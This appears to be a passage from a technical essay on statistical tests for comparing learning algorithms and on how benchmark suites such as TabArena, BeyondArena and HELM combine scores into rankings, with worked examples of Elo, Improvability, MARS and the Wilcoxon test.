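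Their second proposal, the conservative Z test, estimates the variance from extra model fits instead of a guess. The researcher randomly splits the table into two halves, cross-validates within each half and takes half the squared difference between the two results. Because the halves share no rows, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for training sets of less than half the usual size. The variance is probably larger with smaller training sets, which would make the estimate too high and the test conservative. The estimate is also very noisy, so the researcher has to average it over 5 to 10 random halvings. With 15 splits and ten halvings, that takes 300 extra fits. In the simulations, the test had about the same power as the corrected t-test, which needs no extra fits.

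Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, criticise both methods. They expect estimates from half-sized datasets to be much too conservative. They also note that the corrected t-test uses only sample sizes and the spread of the errors, so it does not measure the covariance that causes the problem.

### McNemar's test and the 5×2 test

Dietterich preferred two other tests. McNemar's test requires only one training run per algorithm. The researcher counts the test rows that only the first predictor gets wrong, $n_{01}$, and those that only the second gets wrong, $n_{10}$, and computes

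$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

McNemar's test compares two trained predictors using only the test rows that exactly one of them gets wrong. If the network alone is wrong on 10 of 250 test rows and the trees alone are wrong on 25, the statistic is $(|10-25|-1)^2/(10+25) = 5.6$, which is significant at the 5% level because it exceeds 3.84. The test rows are independent of one another, so the calculation is sound, but it applies only to these two trained predictors. Dietterich warned that the test ignores the variation from the choice of training set and from the algorithm's own randomness, and should be used to compare algorithms only if that variation is small. That variation is usually not small for neural networks on small tables.

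His own proposal, the 5×2 cross-validated test, measures that variation. The researcher splits the table in half five times. Each time, both algorithms train on one half and test on the other, and then the halves swap roles, which gives ten differences $d_i^{(1)}, d_i^{(2)}$ for $i = 1, \dots, 5$. The statistic is

$$t = \frac{d_1^{(1)}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{10}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(d_i^{(1)} - d_i^{(2)}\right)^2}}$$

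and its absolute value has to exceed 2.57. The two training sets within a repeat share no rows, which removes one source of dependence. In Dietterich's experiments, the false-positive rate was acceptable and the power slightly higher than that of McNemar's test. According to Riddle (1998), a set of lecture notes on the method, five repeats gave the lowest rate of false positives. Dietterich recommended the 5×2 test when an algorithm is cheap enough to run ten times, and McNemar's test when it can run only once.

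A weakness of the 5×2 cv $t$ statistic is that its numerator uses only the first of the ten differences. Suppose the five pairs, in percentage points, are (1.8, 0.6), (0.9, 1.5), (0.3, 2.3), (1.2, 0.4) and (1.6, 0.6). The denominator is 0.86. If 2.3 comes first, $t$ is 2.67 and the result is significant, but if 0.3 comes first, $t$ is 0.35 and it is not. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not matter. He proposed a test that combines several of the possible statistics, and in his simulations it had both fewer false positives and more power.

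The 5×2 test also compares algorithms trained on only half the table, and their order may differ on the full table. Nadeau and Bengio found that it had low power, and that their corrected test did better even when they discarded 40% of the data so that both tests used training sets of the same size. For a suite that already runs 9 to 60 outer splits, the corrected t-test is the more natural choice because it needs only the scores the suite already has.

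### More splits find the right order without certifying it

Eve and colleagues tested the corrected t-test on tissue scans, where they had enough images to know which of two networks was really better. They compared three image classifiers in pairs at five training sizes, and one classifier was clearly better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For each comparison, they ran cross-validation on 50 small study sets of 30 to 800 images. In nine of the 14 comparisons, the corrected test after 20 splits was not significant in the right direction on any of the 50 sets.

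Cross-validation succeeded in cases where the test failed. At the two largest training sizes, the average over 20 splits put WideResNet below the other two networks in all 50 runs.

| True order | Training images | Average of 20 splits in the right order | Corrected t-test significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet beats WideResNet | 400 | 100% | 10% |
| MobileNet beats WideResNet | 400 | 100% | 10% |
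| DenseNet beats WideResNet | 640 | 100% | 32% |
| MobileNet beats WideResNet | 640 | 100% | 26% |

Some of this gap is normal, because two networks' average scores can be in the right order in almost every run and still differ by less than two standard errors in many of them. But if the order is right in 50 runs out of 50, a test with an accurate standard error should be significant in roughly 30% of runs or more, so the 10% suggests that the correction was too large for these networks. The correction also seemed too large when there was no true difference. When Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself, the test was significant in less than 3% of runs on average, although it allows 5%. The test therefore gives few false positives, but it has rather low power on small datasets.

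Extra splits still help cross-validation rank models correctly. Eve and colleagues tested this with forests of 2, 20 and 200 randomised trees, where more trees are always better. They measured how large a table had to be for cross-validation to find the full order 95% of the time. Ten splits needed a table about 11 times smaller than a single split, and 100 splits needed one about 92 times smaller. These forests differ in performance far more than the leading models in a benchmark usually do, so extra splits may reduce the required table size less when models are close.

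A researcher choosing between two algorithms should therefore pick the one with the better average over many splits, even if the difference isn't significant. Significance matters when someone wants to publish a claim that one algorithm is better. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the two are equal, and in the Eve experiment that conclusion would usually have been wrong.

### What a cross-validated score estimates

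So far the aim has been to compare learning algorithms by their average performance over possible training sets. Bates and colleagues show that a cross-validated score is a poor estimate of the error of the model just trained, though many people read it as one.

For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validated error contains no information about whether a particular training set gave a lucky or an unlucky fit. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data. The coefficients and the residuals are known to be independent once the input columns are fixed. The cross-validated error is closer to the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population. They prove that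 a single train-test split, the bootstrap (refitting on rows resampled with replacement) and a classical formula called Mallows's $C_p$ also give no information about the particular fit.

This works for benchmark suites, which are meant to measure average performance. It is less useful to a company that ships one fitted classifier in every instrument it sells. The company should test that classifier on newly labelled rows.

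Like the naive t-test, the usual confidence interval around a cross-validated error wrongly treats the $n$ individual test errors as independent, although every row is also used for training. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 rows with 1,000 columns, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss it only 10% of the time, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

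Their remedy is a procedure that they call nested cross-validation, though it has nothing to do with tuning. With ten folds, one round works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate within the other nine, which gives an average error $E_{\text{in}}$.
2. Train on all nine folds and test on the fold set aside, which gives an average error $E_{\text{out}}$.
3. Record $(E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}})^2$, and also the variance of the individual errors in the fold set aside divided by its number of rows.
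4. Repeat for the other nine folds, average both quantities and subtract the second average from the first.

The squared gap in step 3 reflects both the error in the cross-validated estimate and the noise from testing on a small held-out fold. Subtracting the second quantity removes that noise and leaves an estimate of how far off cross-validation is. Bates and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased. This doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, which concerns estimates from a single ordinary run of cross-validation, because this method trains additional models on smaller subsets. In Bates and colleagues' experiments, the resulting intervals missed the true error about as often as they should.

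The method requires 100 fits per round instead of ten, and several rounds for a stable result. Few suites would have enough compute to run it on a neural network tuned over 200 configurations per fit. The method also requires a score that is an average over rows, so it does not work for AUC.

Other intervals need no extra fits but rely on large-sample theory. Bates and colleagues discuss two from 2020, by Austern and Zhou and by Bayle and others. Both assume that the algorithm is stable, meaning that changing one training row hardly changes its predictions. Bates and colleagues doubt that this holds for small tables or tables with very many columns. The interval by Bayle and others also covers a different quantity, the average error of the particular predictors trained during cross-validation. Published intervals are therefore comparable only if they cover the same quantity.

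### A different shuffle of the same table

A test can also give different results on the same data if the researcher shuffles the rows differently. Bouckaert and Frank studied this replicability in 2004 by measuring how often two independent runs of a test on the same table agree. Eve and colleagues credit them with showing that the number of repetitions changes how such tests behave.

In the opening example, suppose the average difference over all possible splits of the table is exactly 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between splits, and that the differences are normally distributed. Each researcher who reshuffles the table gets a new random sample of these splits. The chances of a significant result, and of two researchers agreeing, are roughly as follows.

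| Test | Splits | Chance of a significant result | Chance that two researchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 62% | 53% |
| Naive | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected | 10 | 13% | 77% |
| Corrected | 100 | 5% | 91% |

With ten splits, two researchers who use the naive test reach the same conclusion barely more than half the time. Extra splits make both tests more replicable, so they are worth running even though they can't make this difference significant. With 100 splits, the naive test is perfectly replicable but still unjustified, because everyone who uses it ignores the same uncertainty about which rows ended up in the dataset.

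When a suite stores its splits, everyone who downloads the scores and runs the same test gets the same answer. This agreement makes it easy to miss that the answer still depends on one draw of the splits.

### BeyondArena's count of datasets won

Suites use tests of this kind to count the datasets each model wins. In BeyondArena, a model wins a dataset if it significantly outperforms the others on it. *Beyond IID* checks this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the outer splits, which ranks the score differences by size and tests whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. On datasets with three or fewer splits, a model must instead win every split.

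The Wilcoxon test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, but it still assumes that they are independent. *Beyond IID* describes a correction for the number of models in its per-dataset tables, but not for the overlap between splits.

The effect is easy to estimate under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption that the loss depends only on the row. Each complete round of BeyondArena's repeated three-fold cross-validation tests every row once, so under this assumption every round gives the same average, and repeating it adds no information. A test that treats all the splits as independent then understates the variance of the mean difference by these factors:

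| Training rows | Outer splits | Variance too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 to 250,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 500 to 2,500 | 30 | 14.5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 60 | 29.5 |

The test is therefore most lenient on the smallest tables, where the scores are noisiest. In the last row, it would find a significant difference between two equally good models about 70% of the time. Real predictors do change with the training set, so later rounds add some information and the true factors are probably smaller. False winners are rarer than false differences between two models, because a model has to beat all its rivals to win a dataset.

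The rule works differently on datasets with few splits. With a single split, the model with the best score wins automatically. With four or five splits, as some temporal datasets may have, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot be significant at the 5% level, because even if one model wins all five splits, the p-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. The counts for large and temporal data therefore aren't strictly comparable with those for small random-split tables.

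*Beyond IID* reports that foundation models significantly outperform all other models on 50% of the datasets and match the best other model on another 20%. A test that allowed for overlap would turn some of the wins into ties, so the 50% is probably too high. It would also turn some of the 42 clear losses into ties, so the combined 70% is, if anything, too low. The losses on tables with more than 250,000 training rows would change least, because most of those tables have three splits or fewer and the Wilcoxon test is not used on them.

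## Combining scores from many datasets into one ranking

A suite needs a formula to turn its results matrix into a ranking, and the choice of formula can change which algorithm comes first. Here is an invented matrix of errors for three models on five datasets, where lower is better.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
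| B | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Model A narrowly beats model B on four datasets but loses by a lot on dataset 4. Model C is usually well behind but wins on dataset 5.

### Six formulas

Let $e_{id}$ be the error of model $i$ on dataset $d$, with $N$ datasets and $k$ models. The simplest summary is the mean error:

$$\bar e_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} e_{id}$$

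B has a lower mean error than A (0.176 versus 0.204), but only because of dataset 4. Without that dataset, A would have the lower mean, 0.155 versus 0.170. The mean keeps the size of every difference, but it makes sense only if an error of 0.10 means the same on every dataset. If one dataset had an RMSE of about €40,000 and the others had errors below 1, that dataset would determine the ranking.

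Min-max normalisation puts the datasets on a common scale by giving the best model 0 and the worst model 1 on each:

$$n_{id} = \frac{e_{id} - \min_j e_{jd}}{\max_j e_{jd} - \min_j e_{jd}}$$

The suite then averages $n_{id}$ over the datasets. B ranks only slightly ahead of A, with an average of 0.26 against 0.28. Normalising discards how far apart the models' errors were on each dataset. Coming last on dataset 5 therefore raises B's average as much as coming last on dataset 4 raises A's, even though the best and worst errors differ by only 0.05 on dataset 5 and by 0.20 on dataset 4.

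The mean rank uses only the order of the models. With $r_{id}$ as the rank of model $i$ on dataset $d$, where 1 is best,

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} r_{id}$$

A has a mean rank of 1.6 and B has 2.0. A loses by 0.20 on dataset 4 and C loses by 0.10 on dataset 1, but both drop two places.

The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, counting a tie as half a win. A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 5 and C wins 3. The win rate $W_i$ has the same information as the mean rank, because

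$$\bar r_i = 1 + (k-1)(1 - W_i)$$

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins into a scale. Each model gets a rating $R_i$, and the ratings are those that best fit the observed wins under the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

In the example, the fit puts A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. When every pair of models is compared on every dataset, the ratings always put the models in the same order as their win rates. Like ranks, Elo discards the margins, and it also loses some of the detail about which model beat which. The fitted ratings give A a 64% chance of beating B and a 76% chance of beating C, but A beat B on four of the five datasets and C on only three.

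Improvability measures how much lower the best error on a dataset is than the model's own, as a percentage of the model's error:

$$I_{id} = \frac{e_{id} - \min_j e_{jd}}{e_{id}} \times 100\%$$

The suite averages Improvability over the datasets, and lower is better. B leads with 9.4%, against 11.5% for A. Improvability keeps the size of differences but discards the units, so it works for scores on any scale that starts at zero. It gives a lot of weight to datasets on which the best error is close to zero. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.998 has an Improvability of 50% if the best AUC is 0.999.

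| | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.240 | B |
| Mean normalised error | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean rank | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | A |
| Win rate | 70% | 50% | 30% | A |
| Elo (B set to 1,000) | 1,100 | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| Improvability | 11.5% | 9.4% | 36.7% | B |

Both answers are reasonable. A is the better choice for someone who wants the model that usually performs best, and B suits someone who needs to avoid an occasional large loss.

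### How other models change the order

Now suppose someone submits three slightly worse copies of B, with errors 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 higher than B's on every dataset. The original errors don't change.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.176 |
| Mean normalised error | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Mean rank | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
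| Pairwise wins | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 19 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Elo lead over the other | 100 | | | 36 |
| Improvability | 11.5% | 9.4% | 11.5% | 9.4% |

B now leads on every measure, although A still beats B on four of the five datasets. On dataset 4, A used to lose to two models and now loses to five, so its rank there falls from 3 to 6. B beats all its copies on every dataset, so its ranks don't change.

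Adding a stronger classifier can also reverse the order of two others. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, using scores where higher is better. The first classifier scores 0.8 on three datasets and 0.6 on two, while the second scores 0.6 on the three and 0.8 on the two. Their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so the first is ahead. When a third classifier that scores 0.9 on the three and 0.7 on the two is added, the mean ranks of the first two become 2.4 and 2.2, which puts the second ahead of the first.

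This also happens on real leaderboards. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) averaged the ranks of language models over several metrics, including running time, and found that adding one model, Llama-2, to a list of 15 changed the order near the top. Near-copies are common too. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (Painsky, 2026) reanalysed a 2014 study of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. Many of the classifiers were the same algorithm in different software packages. Painsky kept only one package's versions, because the winner among near-identical entries is mostly a matter of chance.

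Adding copies of B doesn't change normalised error or Improvability, but adding other models can. If a model D matches the worst of the three original errors on datasets 1, 2, 3 and 5 and has an error of 0.90 on dataset 4, it widens the range of errors on dataset 4. A's normalised error there falls from 1 to 0.29, and A takes the lead, 0.14 to 0.26. Improvability changes only when a new model sets a new best score on a dataset. If a model E matches C except for an error of 0.10 on dataset 4, both A and B are far from the best there. A's failure then counts for relatively less, and A leads, 16.5% to 19.4%.

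Of the six formulas, only the mean error gives A and B scores that do not depend on the other models, but it needs scores on a common scale. The geometric mean of the errors also does not depend on the other models, and it does not need a common scale because changing the units on a dataset multiplies every model's result by the same factor. It is 0.153 for B and 0.161 for A. However, it fails if any error is zero, and a drop from 0.002 to 0.001 changes it as much as a drop from 0.4 to 0.2.

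Economists have studied these problems since the 1950s in voting theory, with voters in place of datasets. Comparing each pair of models by majority keeps other models from affecting the result, but it can produce a cycle. If three datasets order the models as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* found such cycles among language models. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can produce a consistent order for every set of rankings while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and not simply copying one voter. A suite that combines ranks from many datasets into a single ranking therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions, and most let the order of two models depend on the other models.

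Suites can reduce this problem by keeping a fixed set of comparison models, entering each algorithm once, and publishing the results matrix so that anyone can compare two models directly.

### What TabArena and BeyondArena report

Both suites use Elo as their main score. Erickson and colleagues adopted it from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena compares some pairs of models far more often than others, and Elo corrects for that. TabArena compares every pair on every dataset, so Elo gives the same order as the mean rank and only adds a scale that readers can convert to win probabilities.

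Elo ratings only have meaning relative to each other, so a suite has to fix one model's rating. BeyondArena sets untuned XGBoost to 1,000, while TabArena uses an untuned random forest. Ratings from the two suites aren't comparable even after shifting them to the same reference model. Untuned XGBoost is 229 points above untuned random forest in TabArena but only 125 points above it in BeyondArena, because the datasets and the competing models are different.

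*Beyond IID* reports Improvability alongside Elo because Improvability is sensitive to the size of performance gaps. This matters most on datasets where the models nearly tie. On the Kaggle repeat-customer data described earlier, the 27 entries would still rank from 1 to 27, but the worst model's Improvability is only about 7%.

The two scores disagree about first place in BeyondArena. The table shows the five entries with the highest Elo. It also includes the harmonic mean rank,

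$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \frac{1}{r_{id}}\right)^{-1}$$

which rewards first places much more than the ordinary mean rank does.

| Entry | Elo | Improvability | Mean rank | Harmonic mean rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,283 | 10.3% | 7.2 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,224 | 9.6% | 8.9 | 3.0 | 24.5 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1,212 | 11.8% | 9.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
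| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,208 | 12.4% | 9.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,205 | 9.8% | 9.5 | 2.7 | 33.3 |

RealMLP leads on Elo, TabPFN-2.6 on Improvability, and TabICLv2 on the harmonic mean rank and the number of datasets won. The foundation models' lead on Improvability is small, and TabPFN-2.6 ranks first on it even though its scores on the 22 largest datasets are taken from an untuned random forest. The 95% intervals for the Elo ratings of RealMLP and TabPFN-2.6 overlap slightly.

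The list of entries may contribute to RealMLP's lead on Elo. BeyondArena enters each traditional algorithm in three versions and each foundation model in only one, so RealMLP's best version competes alongside two weaker versions of itself, like B and its copies. On a dataset where TabPFN-2.6 does badly, it can fall behind all three versions of RealMLP.

A rough check suggests that this is only part of the explanation. RealMLP's mean rank of 7.2 among 27 entries is a win rate of 76%, compared with 70% for TabPFN-2.6. If RealMLP beat its two weaker versions on every dataset, its win rate against the other 24 entries would still be 74%. The check doesn't correct for the extra places that TabPFN-2.6 loses to those versions. Improvability doesn't have this problem, since a weaker version almost never has the best score.

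In TabArena, RealMLP leads on both Elo and Improvability, but the two scores rank LightGBM and CatBoost in opposite orders. With tuning and ensembling, LightGBM is 43 Elo points ahead because it wins more often, but CatBoost has the better Improvability (7.6% compared with 8.3%) because it stays closer to the best score.

TabArena also publishes a normalised score that gives the best model on each dataset 1 and the median model 0. It sets negative scores to 0 so that very bad results can't stretch the scale. In the five-dataset example, A scores 0.6 and B and C each score 0.2, because with only three models the score equals the share of datasets each model wins. This puts A first, whereas the min-max version puts B first, so a paper that reports a "normalised score" has to define it.

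*Beyond IID* recommends choosing a score to suit the research question, with Elo as the default. The other options are Improvability, the share of datasets won and the time needed to reach a given performance. This is sensible if authors choose before they see the results. For someone picking a single model without testing alternatives, Improvability seems more useful, because it shows how much accuracy they are likely to lose by their choice. Someone who plans to try several models and keep the best should look at the harmonic mean rank or the number of wins. Erickson and colleagues argue that a model that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad is more likely to be useful in combination with others than one that is always mediocre.

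### Language-model suites

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced the HELM suite and used it to run 30 language models on many tasks, recording several metrics for each run. The output of one run includes an exact-match accuracy of 0.571, a calibration error of 0.221 and a measure of running time. Averaging such different quantities would be meaningless, so HELM's original leaderboard used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. This works for any mixture of units, but a developer could raise a model's mean win rate by submitting weaker versions of it, as the copies of B show.

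HELM's later leaderboard for Arabic ranks models by their mean score. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, reports that one model had the highest mean and also came first on six of the individual tests. The method of combining scores therefore probably made little difference to which model ranked first.

A mean also depends on how much weight each test gets, and weighting them equally is itself a choice. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a leaderboard built from six language-model tests. When every set of weights was equally likely, the leading model changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the random weights stayed closer to equal, the leader still changed in 19% of draws.

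Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights counted almost the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left nine of the top ten models in the top ten but moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places. *BenchScope* concludes that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights.

In the five-dataset example, B has the lower mean error as long as dataset 4 gets more than about 7% of the weight and the other four share the rest equally. B therefore keeps its lead under most changes of weight but loses it if dataset 4 is removed. A suite builder can check any close result the same way by leaving out one dataset at a time.

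### Ranks that take margins into account

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, criticise ranks for "magnitude-blindness", since they count a win by 0.01% and one by 50% the same. Their method multiplies each rank by a weight that grows as a model's score approaches the worst score on the dataset. In terms of the normalised error $n_{id}$, the weight and the final score are

$$w_{id} = \frac{1}{1 - n_{id}}, \qquad \hat R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d r_{id}\, w_{id}$$

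The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model instead gets the largest of the other models' weights plus the largest gap between neighbouring weights.

In one invented scenario, model A has an accuracy of 0.95 and model B has 0.50 on twenty datasets. On twenty more, A has 0.94 and B has 0.95. A third model has 0.30 on all forty. A and B tie with a mean rank of 1.5, but the MARS formula gives about 1.5 for A and 3.8 for B. Most people would agree that A is better. However, all six scenarios use artificial data and were designed to show where ordinary ranks mislead.

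On the five-dataset matrix, MARS puts B first with 2.93, ahead of A with 3.07 and C with 3.20. B's lead over A fits the other measures that use margins, but C scores surprisingly well given that it is far behind on three datasets. On dataset 1, C's error is nearly twice B's, but C's weight is only 1.22 because A and B are close together. On dataset 5, where the errors are more evenly spread, B comes last by a much smaller margin and gets a weight of 2.33. The penalty for coming last is smallest when the last model is furthest from the rest.

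Adding the three copies of B causes a bigger problem, because B is no longer last on dataset 5. Its error is 0.003 below that of its worst copy, on a scale 0.053 wide, so its weight jumps to $0.053/0.003 = 17.7$. The scores become 4.8 for A, 6.7 for C and 12.1 for B. Three weaker copies put B ahead of A on mean rank, and under MARS they drop it from first place to behind C. MARS accounts for the margins between models, but it depends even more than mean rank does on which other models are in the table.

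MARS also changes how large a difference in scores has to be to count as significant. In the only scenario meant to be realistic, with eight models and 40 datasets, it finds no significant difference between models with base accuracies of 0.92 and 0.85. Rajabinasab and colleagues see this as a strength, because noise could swap their order. But most of the noise they added is shared by all the models on a dataset. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per model, so the better model should win on about 99% of datasets. The non-significant result looks more like a lack of statistical power. Rajabinasab and colleagues let researchers decide whether to use MARS instead of ordinary ranks, alongside them, or not at all.

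### The chance of winning the next dataset

Painsky asks a narrower question: which algorithm is most likely to come first on a new dataset? Counting past wins is the obvious estimate. It gives 60% for A and 20% each for B and C in the example. This ignores the fact that B came second three times and C only once. Painsky therefore estimates the probability from several places at once:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\left(w_1 r_i^{(1)} + w_2 r_i^{(2)} + w_3 r_i^{(3)} + \dots\right)$$

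Here $r_i^{(1)}$ is the number of datasets on which model $i$ came first, $r_i^{(2)}$ the number on which it came second, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

He proposes two ways to set the weights. One fixes them in advance to protect against the worst case, in which some model always comes second and never wins. If only the top two places count, the weight on first place is then

$$w_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{2N+2}$$

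With five datasets, $w_1$ is 0.917 and the estimates are 57% for A, 23% for B and 20% for C. With 142 datasets, $w_1$ is 0.997, and the method amounts to counting wins.

The other way is to learn the weights from the data by leaving out one dataset at a time, estimating the probabilities from the rest, and choosing the weights that best predict the winners on the datasets left out. Painsky usually weights only the top three places and doesn't give a lower place more weight than a higher one. On the five-dataset matrix, the best weights are equal, and since all three models are always in the top three, each gets a probability of one third. Five datasets and three models are too few for this method.

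Painsky's method does better on larger studies. He applied it to the 36 difficult datasets that McElfresh and colleagues had selected. CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only 5. His method ranked XGBoost first (27.8%) and CatBoost second (24.5%), while a version of Elo and a method based on rank points both ranked CatBoost first.

To test the methods, Painsky estimated the probabilities on some of the datasets and scored them on the others by log-loss. His method scored 1.78, simple counting 1.86, rank points 1.91 and the Elo-type model 1.97. A log-loss of 1.78 corresponds to giving the actual winner a probability of about 17%, compared with 16% for simple counting. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and it was even smaller in two other large studies.

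The copies of B don't affect the estimates for A and B when the weights are fixed, because none of the copies takes a first or second place from either model. A slightly better copy of A would take all of A's wins and reduce A's chance of winning from 57% to 5%. The lower figure is correct as a win probability, but it is a poor guide to whether A is a good model. Win probabilities are therefore most useful when the entries are clearly different algorithms.

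### Orderings that leave some pairs undecided

Every method so far has to rank A and B, although which is better depends on how much a user minds large errors. Stochastic dominance ranks one model above another only if every user who prefers smaller errors would agree. For a single score, this can be checked by sorting each model's errors and comparing them position by position.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
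|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B is at least as good as C in every position, so B dominates C. A has smaller errors than B at the low end and larger ones at the high end, so neither dominates the other. Neither A nor C dominates the other either, because of A's error of 0.40. If a user needs errors of at most 0.10, A succeeds on two datasets and B on one. If the limit is 0.35, B succeeds on all five and A on four.

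Adding other models can't change any of these results, since each comparison uses only the two models involved. Jansen and colleagues value the method for this reason, and they extend it to several scores at once, such as accuracy, AUC and the Brier score. They represent a user by a utility function, which assigns a value to every combination of scores. The function must rise when all the scores improve, and rise more when the improvement is larger on every score. One algorithm dominates another if its average utility over the datasets is higher for every such function, which can be checked by linear programming.

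Using the sizes of differences ranks more pairs of models than ordinary stochastic dominance does. With a single score on which equal differences always count equally, the method reduces to comparing mean scores, so it ranks every pair, and B beats A. The suite builder can also set a minimum difference in utility that counts, and raising it allows more pairs to be ranked.

Jansen and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 16 two-class datasets from the UCI repository, using those three scores. Gradient-boosted trees dominated all the others. Random forests and boosted stumps (very small trees) shared second place, with neither dominating the other. Raising the minimum difference as far as the data allowed made it possible to rank several pairs of linear models, but not random forests against boosted stumps, or two of the linear models against each other.

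However, this approach needs scores that mean the same thing on every dataset, the condition that ranks were meant to avoid. Jansen and colleagues think that researchers can meet it if they specify the task in enough detail. This is plausible for accuracy or AUC, but harder for a suite that mixes AUC with RMSE in euros and degrees. If many leading models differ only slightly, a large part of the table might also stay undecided. For A and B, an undecided result would at least direct a user to check whether their own data resemble dataset 4.

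## Testing differences across many datasets

If a suite happens to contain a few more datasets that suit one of two equally good algorithms, that algorithm will rank higher. A statistical test across datasets estimates how often the choice of datasets would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if neither algorithm were better in general.

### Why the number of datasets is the sample size

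Scores from overlapping splits of one dataset are correlated, so they need the corrected t-test. Demšar points out that this problem disappears in a comparison across datasets. Cross-validation is used there only to estimate one score per algorithm and dataset, and the test estimates chance variation from how much the difference between two algorithms changes across datasets. Overlap between folds therefore can't inflate the false positive rate. Extra folds or rows also don't increase the sample size, which is 14 for a suite of 14 datasets.

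This argument assumes that each score is a reliable estimate. Noise in the scores makes the differences more variable, so the test misses more real differences, but it doesn't create false ones. Bias is worse because no test across datasets can detect it. For example, if a researcher tunes one algorithm on the test rows, every difference shifts in that algorithm's favor.

The argument also assumes that the datasets are independent. Near-duplicates violate this assumption, such as the six versions of the same handwritten digits in the OpenML100. In the PMLB collection, Erickson and colleagues counted 118 tables generated from the Feynman physics equations and 62 from another family of artificial functions.

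Counting related datasets separately makes false positives more likely. Under the sign test, which only counts wins, a difference is significant if one algorithm wins on at least 15 of 20 datasets. Two equally good algorithms will produce such a result 4% of the time if the datasets are unrelated, but 21% of the time if six of them are versions of one problem, so that the same algorithm wins all six. A researcher can avoid this by averaging each algorithm's results on related datasets into one score before testing.

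### Two algorithms: the Wilcoxon test

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two algorithms. His example is the comparison of C4.5 with and without a tuned minimum leaf size. The test ranks the 14 differences in AUC by size, ignoring their signs:

| Dataset | Difference | Rank | Dataset | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 | Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
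| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 | Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | +0.017 | 9 |
| Adult | +0.005 | 3.5 | Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 | Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 | Contraceptive choice | +0.033 | 12 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 | Rheumatism | +0.047 | 13 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 | Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

Datasets with equal differences share the average of their ranks. The researcher then adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately, splitting the ranks of the two datasets with no difference equally between the two sums. The gains sum to 93 and the losses to 12. If tuning made no difference, each sum would be around 52.5. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so 12 is significant.

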